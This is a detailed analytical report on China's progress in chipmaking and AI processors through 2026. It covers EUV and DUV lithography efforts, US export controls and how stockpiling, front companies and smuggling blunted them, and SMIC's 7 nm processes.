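ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. A team that included former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025, and Huawei helps coordinate the work.

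The prototype could generate EUV light and was undergoing tests, but it had not made a working chip. ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match those dimensions, the team made the prototype many times larger to get more power, and it fills almost an entire factory floor. Its main weakness was the optics, because the researchers had struggled to obtain anything like Zeiss's mirrors. A Chinese institute in Changchun had brought the EUV light into the optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement. By August 2026 the machine had still not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

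This account comes from a few anonymous sources, although they gave Reuters considerable detail, much of it unflattering to the project. The prototype is decent evidence that Chinese engineers understand how an EUV machine works. But because it contains parts from old ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, it is much weaker evidence that China could build a second one, let alone dozens, from domestic parts.

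Other Chinese teams are working on light sources alone. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a startup spun out of a Tsinghua University plasma laboratory in 2024, showed a prototype in Shanghai. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* reported that the company's product page lists an output above 15 watts and continuous operation for more than 100 hours. Staff at the exhibition said that 90 percent of the system was domestic and that mass production was three to five years away, but both figures refer to the light source, not a complete machine.

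ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018, and in April 2025 it demonstrated 1,000 watts. If throughput rises in proportion to power, a 15-watt source would expose seven or eight wafers an hour, compared with 125 for a 250-watt source. If both machines ran 90 percent of the time and each wafer needed 15 EUV exposures, the 250-watt machine could handle about 5,400 wafers a month and the 15-watt machine about 320. The comparison is rough because Langdao gives 15 watts as a minimum and does not say where in the system it measured the output. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names output power and long-term stability as the main remaining engineering problems.

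Two older efforts are further along on some measures. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method, which combines a laser with an electrical discharge. Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, leads a team whose source turns 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent. Researchers at Tsinghua have proposed producing the light without tin, using a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference, but that remains an academic project.

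Some specialists think these announcements are partly political. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, said China may want to convince the United States and its allies that export restrictions are pointless and should be lifted. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, added that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity helps them attract funds. Ahn recalled that a Chinese 193 nm machine drew attention some years ago, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* also urges caution about Chinese announcements.

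This is a plausible reading of Langdao's prototype, which the company showed at an exhibition. The Shenzhen machine is less likely to have been meant for publicity, because China kept that project secret and gave recruits false names to use at work.

### When could China have a usable EUV machine?

Forecasts run from 2028 to the 2040s, but the forecasters have different milestones in mind.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
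|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, in Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, in Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, in AI Futures Project | EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use | By 2030 |
| ASML's chief executive, in AI Futures Project | Catching up with ASML | 10–15 years behind in 2024 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial production at 5 nm | 2037–2044 |

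Analysts at the bank UBS think China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They put China's capabilities at about ASML's level in 2004, some 15 years before ASML began mass-producing EUV machines. At ASML's pace, China would start mass-producing them in about 2041. Jo also found that experts doubted China could have a viable machine within ten years.

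The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used ASML's history to make two estimates of when China could produce 5 nm chips with EUV. The first estimate uses the 23 years between 1997, when American chipmakers formed a consortium to develop EUV, and 2020, when TSMC used it to make 5 nm chips. Adding 23 years to 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, gives 2038, while adding them to 2021, around when it began serious work, gives about 2044. The second compares the Shenzhen prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML's customers needed another 12 to 14 years to reach commercial 5 nm production, which for China would mean 2037 to 2039.

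These dates all come from one company, and China's path will differ. The best reason to expect a faster result is that China knows what works. ASML, for example, spent time on xenon before it settled on tin, and its suppliers had to invest without knowing whether EUV would pay. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the task was "no doubt" technically feasible and only the timeline was uncertain. China also has former ASML staff, second-hand parts to take apart, and a state fund with about $48 billion to invest in chips, including lithography. AI may also help, particularly with the millions of lines of code in each machine, although engineers will still have to run physical experiments. The AI Futures Project regards this as a large source of uncertainty.

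Development may also be slower in China. Its suppliers of optics and materials mostly grew out of universities and have little experience of commercial production. Its chipmakers are less able to help than TSMC or Intel was. A less experienced fab may not know whether the lithography machine or some other step caused a bad wafer, and if its yields are already low, it has fewer good wafers to learn from.

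The forecasts of the optimistic insiders and the sceptical analysts could both be roughly right. ASML's prototype made its first full-size test chips in 2008, and products followed 11 years later. If the Shenzhen machine produces chips in 2030 and China then needs only half as long as ASML did, it will reach commercial production in 2035 or 2036. Production in the 2020s looks very unlikely, since the prototype has yet to print anything. Even in the mid-2030s, China's first commercial machines would probably be comparable to those ASML's customers were using around 2019, and China would still have to make them in large numbers.

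### China's own DUV machines

China is closer to replacing immersion DUV machines, and it may need to, because it made its 7 nm chips on machines bought from ASML before export restrictions took effect. Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Reuters, July 2026) that a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun to produce its own and planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Aishengna had taken over teams from Yuliangsheng, a startup linked to Huawei, and from SMEE, the state-backed company that has worked on lithography since 2002.

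The five machines that Reuters described as mass production equal less than 4 percent of the immersion machines ASML can make in a year. Delays at Japanese suppliers of important components limit the number, so tighter export controls could reduce it further. The machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class chips in a single exposure and can reach 7 nm with multipatterning. Nobody has published its speed or overlay. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier version resembled an ASML model from 2008, and that the first machines would go to SMIC and two other chipmakers for testing, not for volume output. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that making a handful of machines is different from making machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

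SMEE's record is a reason for caution, because it announced a 28 nm immersion machine in 2023 that no chipmaker has put into use, and it has sold very few of its older 90 nm model. Chinese suppliers provided 35 percent of the equipment that fabs in China bought in 2025, including over 40 percent of the etching and thin-film deposition tools. Their share of lithography machines was only 18 percent, and most of those were for packaging or older chips.

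Chinese chipmakers have long preferred ASML's machines, which give better yields and process more wafers. That made sense for each company, but it gave SMEE few chances to see its machines fail on a real production line and improve them. One Chinese semiconductor executive said in 2023 that no manufacturer had ever dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab. This began to change in 2025, when SMIC started testing a Yuliangsheng machine. Since the end of that year, the government has required at least half of the equipment for new capacity to be domestic.

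UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years. The AI Futures Project expects machines that can make 7 nm chips to be in large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. It is forecasting when fabs will rely on the machines for advanced chips, which is harder than building them in quantity and comes later. The AI Futures Project made its forecast a month before the news about Aishengna, but it had already assumed that Yuliangsheng would have an immersion machine ready for production around 2027, so the news should not change the forecast much.

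China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. At its target rate of 20 a year, Aishengna would need nine years to build that many.

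## How do export controls lengthen a rival's build-up?

China could import about 180 DUV machines in four years because ASML already knew how to make them. When an export control blocks such purchases, the rival has to develop the input itself, which may take years instead of months. The actual delay depends on what the rival can use in the meantime. China has used weaker products that were still legal, stocks it bought in advance, and smuggled goods.

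### How each control adds time

Denying a rival finished AI processors forces it to make its own, unless it can still buy something nearly as good. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that officials expected the ban to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip that exceeded only one of the limits.

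Nvidia adapted very quickly because its chips contain electrical fuses that it can blow after manufacture, normally to switch off a defective part. It blew fuses on the A100 to slow the chip's connections without reducing its processing power, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the H100, took only minor re-engineering. US officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in that year exceeded $9 billion, although this includes chips of little use for AI.

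The first ban on processors therefore caused almost no delay. The October 2023 rule was more costly for China. Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to comply with it, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted the H20 too in April 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that these imports provided around 220,000 H100e. China therefore paid about $80,000 per H100e, while an H100 sold for around $25,000. This comparison overstates the extra cost, because the H20 is better at running models than its arithmetic speed suggests, but it shows how a control can slow a rival by making each unit of computing power more expensive.

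A rival that switches to its own chip designs still needs a factory to make them. TSMC made Huawei's most advanced chips until 2020, when a US rule stopped it. Huawei had to wait for SMIC, which began producing 7 nm chips in July 2021.

Denying a rival chipmaking tools slows its domestic factories. CSIS's industry sources said ASML was about to ship EUV machines to China in early 2020, and SMIC planned to develop its EUV process with European research centres. SMIC lost both the machines and the experienced partners. By late 2024 it had enough DUV machines for 85,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines, but it was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. A shortage of inspection tools also slows improvements in yield.

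Machines already in the factory still need spare parts and maintenance. After October 2022, American toolmakers had to withdraw their service engineers from advanced Chinese production lines immediately. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands later restricted spare parts and upgrades but not servicing. Their toolmakers argued that if they left, Chinese engineers trained on the same machines would quickly take over the work, and nobody outside would know what the fabs were doing. The toolmakers earn money from servicing, but the argument is plausible. Continued servicing has also kept China's foreign machines running longer than they would have under a complete ban.

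Memory comes last in the assembly of a processor, so a shortage of HBM can leave good dies unused.

| What the rival loses | What it can do instead | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Processors above a performance limit | Buy versions just below the limit | Months, or none |
| All competitive foreign processors | Smuggle some and make the rest | Years |
| Foreign factories for its own designs | Order through front companies, then use domestic fabs | Years, once the front companies fail |
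| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | Stockpile, move tools between fabs, buy domestic ones | Months to a few years |
| DUV machines | Stockpile, then develop its own | Several years, once the stock is in full use |
| EUV machines | Develop its own | A decade or more |
| HBM | Stockpile, use slower memory, develop its own | Little in the first year, then several years |
| Servicing and parts | Train its own engineers and copy the parts | Months at first, perhaps longer as machines age |

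These ranges are rough, and the evidence is most limited for servicing. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions one sign of a short delay, a company telling investors that its operations had stalled because it could not get "bottleneck equipment".

### The controls from 2019 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the American rules. It also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that firms may not supply without a licence.

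| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands withholds the licence ASML needs to ship EUV machines to China |
| May 2019 | The United States puts Huawei on the Entity List |
| May 2020 | The United States extends the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei using American technology |
| December 2020 | The United States puts SMIC on the Entity List |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts AI processors, chipmaking tools and American staff at advanced Chinese fabs |
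| October 2023 | The United States tightens the limits on processors to cover the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | The United States restricts HBM and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | The United States publishes the AI Diffusion Framework, which would limit AI processor exports to most countries |
| May 2025 | The United States announces that it will not enforce the framework |
| December 2025 | The United States announces that it will allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers |
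| November 2026 | The United States formally rescinds most of the framework and restricts exports to five more countries |

After the October 2023 update, CNAS (2023) wrote that controls would have to keep changing to keep up with the technology. The December 2024 rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Some were in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, where BIS saw a risk that goods would be passed on to China. The Diffusion Framework dealt with the same risk on a larger scale. It left 18 countries unrestricted, kept the effective ban on China, and set caps and conditions for almost all other countries.

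McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the H200 is the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for China. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed each application individually. Sellers must certify that their exports will not reduce the supply for American customers, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The chips travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, which charges a 25 percent tariff on them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Even so, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July.

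By then the Chinese government was limiting sales too. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each approved company could buy up to about 100,000 H200s under its US licence, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, although its companies are short of computing power. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each by November, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

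Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any. She did not say why shipments had stopped. At around $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips, so the figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales unless the company has yet to record most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales. An H200 has the same rated arithmetic performance as an H100, so if the figure is right, the chips are a reserve of 600,000 H100 equivalents, about two thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

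A new American rule took effect two days after Kress spoke. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), reports that exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that some would end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule also covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, because BIS (2026) wants to stop those companies from using rentals to avoid the limits on shipments.

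As of December 2026, the American and Chinese governments both limit China's purchases of American AI processors. The bans on EUV machines, advanced chipmaking tools and HBM remain in place, and China has not tried to keep those products out.

### What a month's notice can buy

A rival that expects a ban can prepare for it. Suppose it needs *D* years to develop a substitute, learns of the ban *n* years in advance, and has *S* years' supply in store when the ban takes effect. If it starts work on the substitute as soon as it hears, the shortage will last

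*D* − *n* − *S*

years. Notice helps the rival twice, because it can use the time both to start development and to buy stock. With invented numbers, if the substitute takes five years and a surprise ban leaves the rival with half a year's supply, the shortage lasts four and a half years. If the rival has a year's notice and uses it to buy two years' supply, the shortage lasts only two.

The ban on HBM is the clearest real case. Bloomberg reported the plan in August 2024, and BIS announced the rule on December 2, requiring full compliance by December 31. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline.

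Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. By its figures, Huawei had made about 300,000 processors with four stacks each and 610,000 with eight by the end of 2025, and had lost about a fifth of its packages to defects. That used up some 7.6 million stacks, or roughly half a million a month, and left 2.8 million for 2026. At that rate, Huawei's share of Samsung's December 2024 shipments was enough for almost a year of production. CSIS argued that debating the controls before imposing them had removed the element of surprise.

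Huawei's stockpile delayed the effect of the ban, but Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Stored parts also become outdated. Most of the Samsung memory is an older type that does not fit Huawei's newest processor, so Huawei has to use it in an older model.

Chipmakers stockpiled machines in much the same way. When the United States adds a tool to its export control list, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all. Patel and colleagues found that Chinese companies used such gaps to order years' worth of equipment, paying extra for quick delivery. SMIC bought its DUV machines before Dutch controls took effect in 2023. The memory maker CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List, but it was not added. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment that year, having bought almost none in 2022.

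Some of these tools were sold to factories that were allowed to have them and were later moved elsewhere. CSIS's sources said that two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, told American suppliers that they would make only older chips and had no ties to Huawei. The two companies did not have enough customers to use all the equipment they bought. One source called the strategy "buy everything you can, while you can". In the winter of 2024–25 SMIC acquired the tools it needed from these companies and from a Huawei fab, and installed them in its 7 nm factory or stored them there to install later. A rule that depends on who uses a machine is much harder to enforce after delivery than one that bans the machine from the whole country.

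The United States could give less notice, but American companies are not the only suppliers of these tools, so a sudden ban by one country would mainly transfer orders to its allies' firms. Persuading the allies takes time, during which the plan may leak. In its December 2024 rule, the United States tried to solve this by claiming authority over tools made anywhere that contain even one American chip, but it exempted several partner countries. HBM was a different kind of failure, because the United States let the main supplier, a single South Korean company, keep shipping for four weeks after announcing the rule.

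### Front companies and smugglers

Huawei also used front companies to obtain dies from TSMC after the 2020 rule should have made this impossible. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies, while government officials told CSIS it was more than 2 million. Epoch AI names the buyer as Sophgo, a chip designer, and values the wafers at about $500 million, which is only about $170 a die at the higher count.

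Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, and CSIS's sources said about three quarters of the packages survive assembly. At that rate, 2.9 million dies would make nearly 1.1 million working processors. Patel and colleagues think Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without these dies. In September 2025 they expected the supply to last at most another nine months. A US rule from January 2025 presumes that advanced chips are for restricted AI use unless the designer is approved or the factory can show otherwise, which makes it much harder to obtain dies this way again.

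Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought finished processors equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure, which combines two estimates of the same total, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 530,000 H100e of computing power has been smuggled into China. It started from indictments and news reports that alleged the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, from legal trade outside China. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that computing power. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, and Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centres. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow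 for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up, assuming that investigators detect around a quarter of smuggling.

The other estimate begins with sellers inside China, where it is legal to sell these chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handled in a year (from about 200 to 12,000). It allowed for larger sales during the months in 2025 when the United States blocked the H20, and added chips that buyers import without going through these sellers. The median estimate was 700,000. Epoch AI then ran many simulations of both estimates with different assumptions and averaged the results, giving more weight to the first estimate.

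The agreement between the two estimates only modestly supports the result. Both rely heavily on news reports, including some of the same ones, and their ranges are so wide that they were likely to overlap. The detection rate matters most, and Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate of 452,000 H100e, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, is not independent either, because both it and Epoch AI's resale estimate build on work by CNAS.

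Customs records are a better check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion bought the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100e would have reached China through Malaysia alone. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit investigative group, found a much smaller flow in Chinese government records, which show that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million in about half a year. These purchases reveal little about the total, but they show that even public institutions were willing to buy restricted chips.

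The amount of smuggling also depends on which chips Chinese firms can buy legally. While they could buy the A800 and H800, there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling. That demand grew as the legal options became worse. BIS, which has to enforce the chip controls along with those on every other controlled technology, had fewer than 600 employees in early 2025.

These leaks gave China a lot of computing power, which explains why its progress looked faster than its factories' output would allow, but they do not keep growing on their own.

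### Do controls speed up the rival's own industry?

Critics of export controls argue that they help Chinese industry by guaranteeing it customers. While Chinese fabs could buy ASML's machines, SMEE had few customers whose complaints it could learn from, and Huawei had the same problem with Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimated that Chinese companies legally received about a million Nvidia processors in 2024, at least twice as many as Huawei shipped, even on Patel and colleagues' higher figure. If those companies can't buy from Nvidia, Huawei gets both their money and their complaints about its chips.

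Chinese AI developers now run more of their work on Huawei's processors, which exposes faults in Huawei's software and helps the company design its next generation of processors. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was less worried about advanced chips than before, and that more than 2,000 companies were working with him to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, but ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* disputes this. Both men had reasons to make Chinese industry sound strong, since Huang wanted permission to sell in China and Ren was speaking to the head of state.

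But having customers does not make up for lacking a machine, as Huawei's experience in 2020 supports. Huawei had customers because the Chinese government had ordered its agencies and many state companies to replace all foreign technology within three years, and it had an AI processor ready for production at TSMC. When the United States cut it off from TSMC, Huawei could not make enough chips, and Nvidia got the business instead.

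Memory had a similar effect in 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910C processors in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but about 300,000 with Chinese memory alone. They favour tighter controls and underestimated how well Huawei would adapt. They expected fewer than a million processors of all kinds in 2026, whereas Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million, because about half use a slower memory that China can produce. Even so, the HBM shortage forced Huawei to accept a weaker processor, although it had plenty of customers.

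The Chinese government's behaviour suggests both sides are partly right. In trade talks in 2025 it asked the United States to relax the controls on HBM, but a year later it kept most of the H200s out. Foreign memory helps Huawei make processors, while foreign processors compete with Huawei's. Beijing seems to think that bans on finished processors help its industry and bans on the inputs hurt it, and it is probably right. Keeping the H200s out also weakens the case that lifting the ban on processors would slow Huawei down, because it shows that China can protect Huawei's market by itself.

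People in this debate also tend to measure different things, either the computing power a country produces or the total it has. Suppose that without controls a country would buy ten units of computing power and make one. With controls, it makes two and smuggles one. Its production has doubled, as the critics predicted, but it has three units instead of eleven. The total matters more to a state worried about a rival's AI in the next few years. Over 15 years, the industry's growth might matter more, if it continues after the imports would have stopped mattering.

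### What would settle the question?

Nobody can observe a China without export controls, so the evidence must come from comparisons. One comparison is with products that the controls do not cover, such as hybrid bonders, the machines that join stacked dies. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading foreign maker of one type, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Yet the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. This suggests that China would try to replace foreign machines even without a ban, although Naura's customers may have feared that a ban was coming.

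We can also compare products that the controls cover to different degrees. If guaranteed demand were enough, China should have progressed most where foreign suppliers have been absent longest. EUV is the obvious case, and China has yet to print a chip with it. But EUV machines are also the hardest to make, so we cannot infer from China's slow progress how much of the delay the control caused.

Beijing's import limits prevented a potentially useful test of how American chip sales affect Huawei. If H200s had entered China in large numbers in 2026, analysts could have checked whether Huawei lost orders, raised less money or improved more slowly.

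A better test is now beginning, because the foreign dies and memory are running out. If Huawei's output stalls in 2027 while Chinese companies still want more processors than it can supply, machines and memory are the limit, and extra demand will not remove it. If output keeps growing with Chinese parts, the critics' case becomes much stronger. Production figures alone will not be enough to distinguish these outcomes, since smuggled memory could also sustain output. Analysts will need to take processors apart, as they did with the 910C, which contained TSMC dies and South Korean memory. They may also have to wait, since China is likely to hide its most important advances and the United States may learn of them one or two years late, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*.

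## How far has China got in making its own AI processors since 2019?

In late 2019 SMIC had just begun volume production at 14 nm. By 2026 it was making the logic dies for Huawei's Ascend 950, an AI processor with about half the rated arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100. SMIC mostly stayed four or five years behind TSMC over this period, despite never owning an EUV machine. Huawei has gained less than SMIC's progress suggests, because in 2019 it already had a 7 nm AI processor, the Ascend 910, made by TSMC. SMIC did not start producing comparable dies in large numbers until 2024.

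Much of what outsiders know comes from buying Huawei phones and cutting open their processors. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, SMIC had not published a roadmap identifying its most advanced processes.

### From 14 nm to the Ascend 950

The Chinese government funds the chip industry mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It set up the first fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then added a second of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in May 2024. Together they come to just under $100 billion, roughly what TSMC alone invested from 2023 to 2025. The Big Fund also has to support makers of tools, materials and memory. The third fund put $2 billion into the memory maker CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues. Total state support is larger, because local governments and state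 banks have added a lot of their own money.

| Date | Step in China | TSMC's equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | SMIC starts volume production at 14 nm | 16 nm, 2015 | About 4 years |
| July 2021 | SMIC makes its first 7 nm chips, for bitcoin mining | 7 nm, 2018 | About 3 years |
| August 2023 | Huawei sells a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor | 7 nm phone processors, 2018 | About 5 years |
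| Third quarter of 2024 | SMIC begins to raise output of the die for the Ascend 910B and 910C | Ascend 910, 2019 | About 5 years |
| November 2025 | Huawei sells a phone with a processor on SMIC's N+3 process | 6 nm, 2020 | About 5 years |
| Early 2026 | The Ascend 950PR, also on N+3, is in volume production | AMD's MI250 on 6 nm, late 2021 | About 4 years |

The three-year lag in 2021 understates how far behind SMIC was, because bitcoin-mining chips are relatively easy to make. They are small and repeat one simple circuit many times, so a defect usually disables only a little of the chip. SMIC took two more years to make a phone processor, the Kirin 9000S, in volume on its second 7 nm process, N+2. N+2 is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's N7 (heise online, *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*).

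AI processors are even harder to make because their dies are so large. *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, from Tom's Hardware, puts the Kirin 9000S at about 107 mm² and the Ascend 910B's die at 665 mm². Huawei was already selling the 910B when SMIC began making more of its dies. In 2025 Huawei's main AI processor became the 910C, which has two dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that 653,000 of the 805,000 Ascends Huawei shipped that year were 910Cs. But many of the dies came from TSMC, so these shipments are weak evidence of how many SMIC could make.

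The phone processors are better evidence, because SMIC made them. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, December 2025) found that the new Kirin 9030 was made on N+3, a denser version of SMIC's 7 nm process. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC had developed N+3 with machines bought before 2022 and some domestic ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis later found that the chip's logic was about as dense as that of a chip TSMC had made on its 6 nm process, N6. The TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy judged N+3 substantially less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

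Huawei is no longer the only Chinese company with a domestically made AI processor. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reported that MetaX had been mass-producing its C600 on an entirely domestic process since May.

SMIC's lag behind TSMC may be about to grow. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to raise transistor density by only about 20 percent, to 137 million per square millimetre. That is close to the density of TSMC's first 5 nm process, which entered production in 2020. The first Ascend chip likely to use N+4 is due in late 2028, which would make the lag about eight years. Epoch AI also estimates that TSMC's best process will remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. The delay can lengthen even if that ratio holds steady, because each new generation of chips now adds less density than earlier ones did.

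### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

The densest layers of a 7 nm chip need lines about half as wide as the finest lines an immersion DUV machine can print in one exposure. Chipmakers have two main ways to print them.

One method is to split the pattern between two masks. The machine prints every other line, the fab etches them into the wafer, and the machine then prints the remaining lines in the gaps. If the second exposure lands a few nanometres off, some gaps become too narrow and others too wide, so wires may touch or the chip may run slowly.

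The other way replaces the second exposure with a thin film. The fab prints a set of lines, coats them with the film, and etches it away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the lines, leaving two narrow walls of film where each one stood, and uses the walls as a stencil. Because both walls form on the same line, there is no second exposure to misalign them. Repeating the process gives four lines for every one the machine printed. But the process can only produce parallel lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

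Each extra exposure brings another round of coating, etching, cleaning and measuring. A machine that exposes 280 wafers an hour finishes only 70 an hour if a layer needs four exposures, so the fab needs four times as many machines for that layer. The extra rounds also damage some dies. If, hypothetically, each of 20 extra rounds left 99 percent of the dies unharmed, 82 percent would survive all 20.

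JP Morgan analysts estimated that SMIC took about six months to process a wafer for the 910C and another two to package and assemble the chips, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC usually processes a 7 nm wafer in 90 to 100 days. Multipatterning is probably the main reason for the difference, but it can't be the only one, because TSMC's original 7 nm process also used only DUV. SMIC may have fewer of the best DUV machines, or run its fab less efficiently. The longer cycle also slows SMIC's efforts to raise its yield.

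N+3 pushes the method further. Shilov (2026) reported in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* that its finest wires are closer together than those of Intel's 18A, a much newer process that uses EUV. This is remarkable for DUV machines, but 18A still has a much higher transistor density, and N+3 can't match the speed or energy efficiency of modern processes. Krishnamurthy expected the tightly packed wires to cause significant yield problems. SemiAnalysis concluded that N+3 is less mature and more expensive than N6, despite the similar density.

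Epoch AI estimates that N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. N3P, the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin processors, fits 224 million, so Huawei gets about half as many transistors from the same area of silicon.

### Is SMIC short of advanced capacity?

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafer starts a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative. TSMC's 3 nm lines alone reached 160,000 to 175,000 a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). Even if SMIC used N+3 for every advanced wafer, TSMC's 3 nm lines could print more than five times as many transistors as SMIC. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026)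 reported that TSMC was expanding its 2 nm capacity towards 100,000 wafers a month.

SMIC is much smaller than TSMC, and analysts disagree about whether it is too small for Huawei. Patel and colleagues argued that logic dies were no longer the bottleneck, since at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies. They thought SMIC had given the Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips had better yields and made more business sense. They expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get only about a quarter as many from Chinese fabs that year (600,000 to 650,000 large dies) and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026.

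Huawei has since shrunk its dies, so it needs fewer wafers to make the same number of processors. The 910C contains two dies of about 665 mm², and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70 percent of SMIC's 137 mm² phone dies work. On that assumption, the simple yield formula gives a yield of 18 percent for the 910C's dies and 35 percent for the 950's. A wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, so it would provide enough working dies for seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s.

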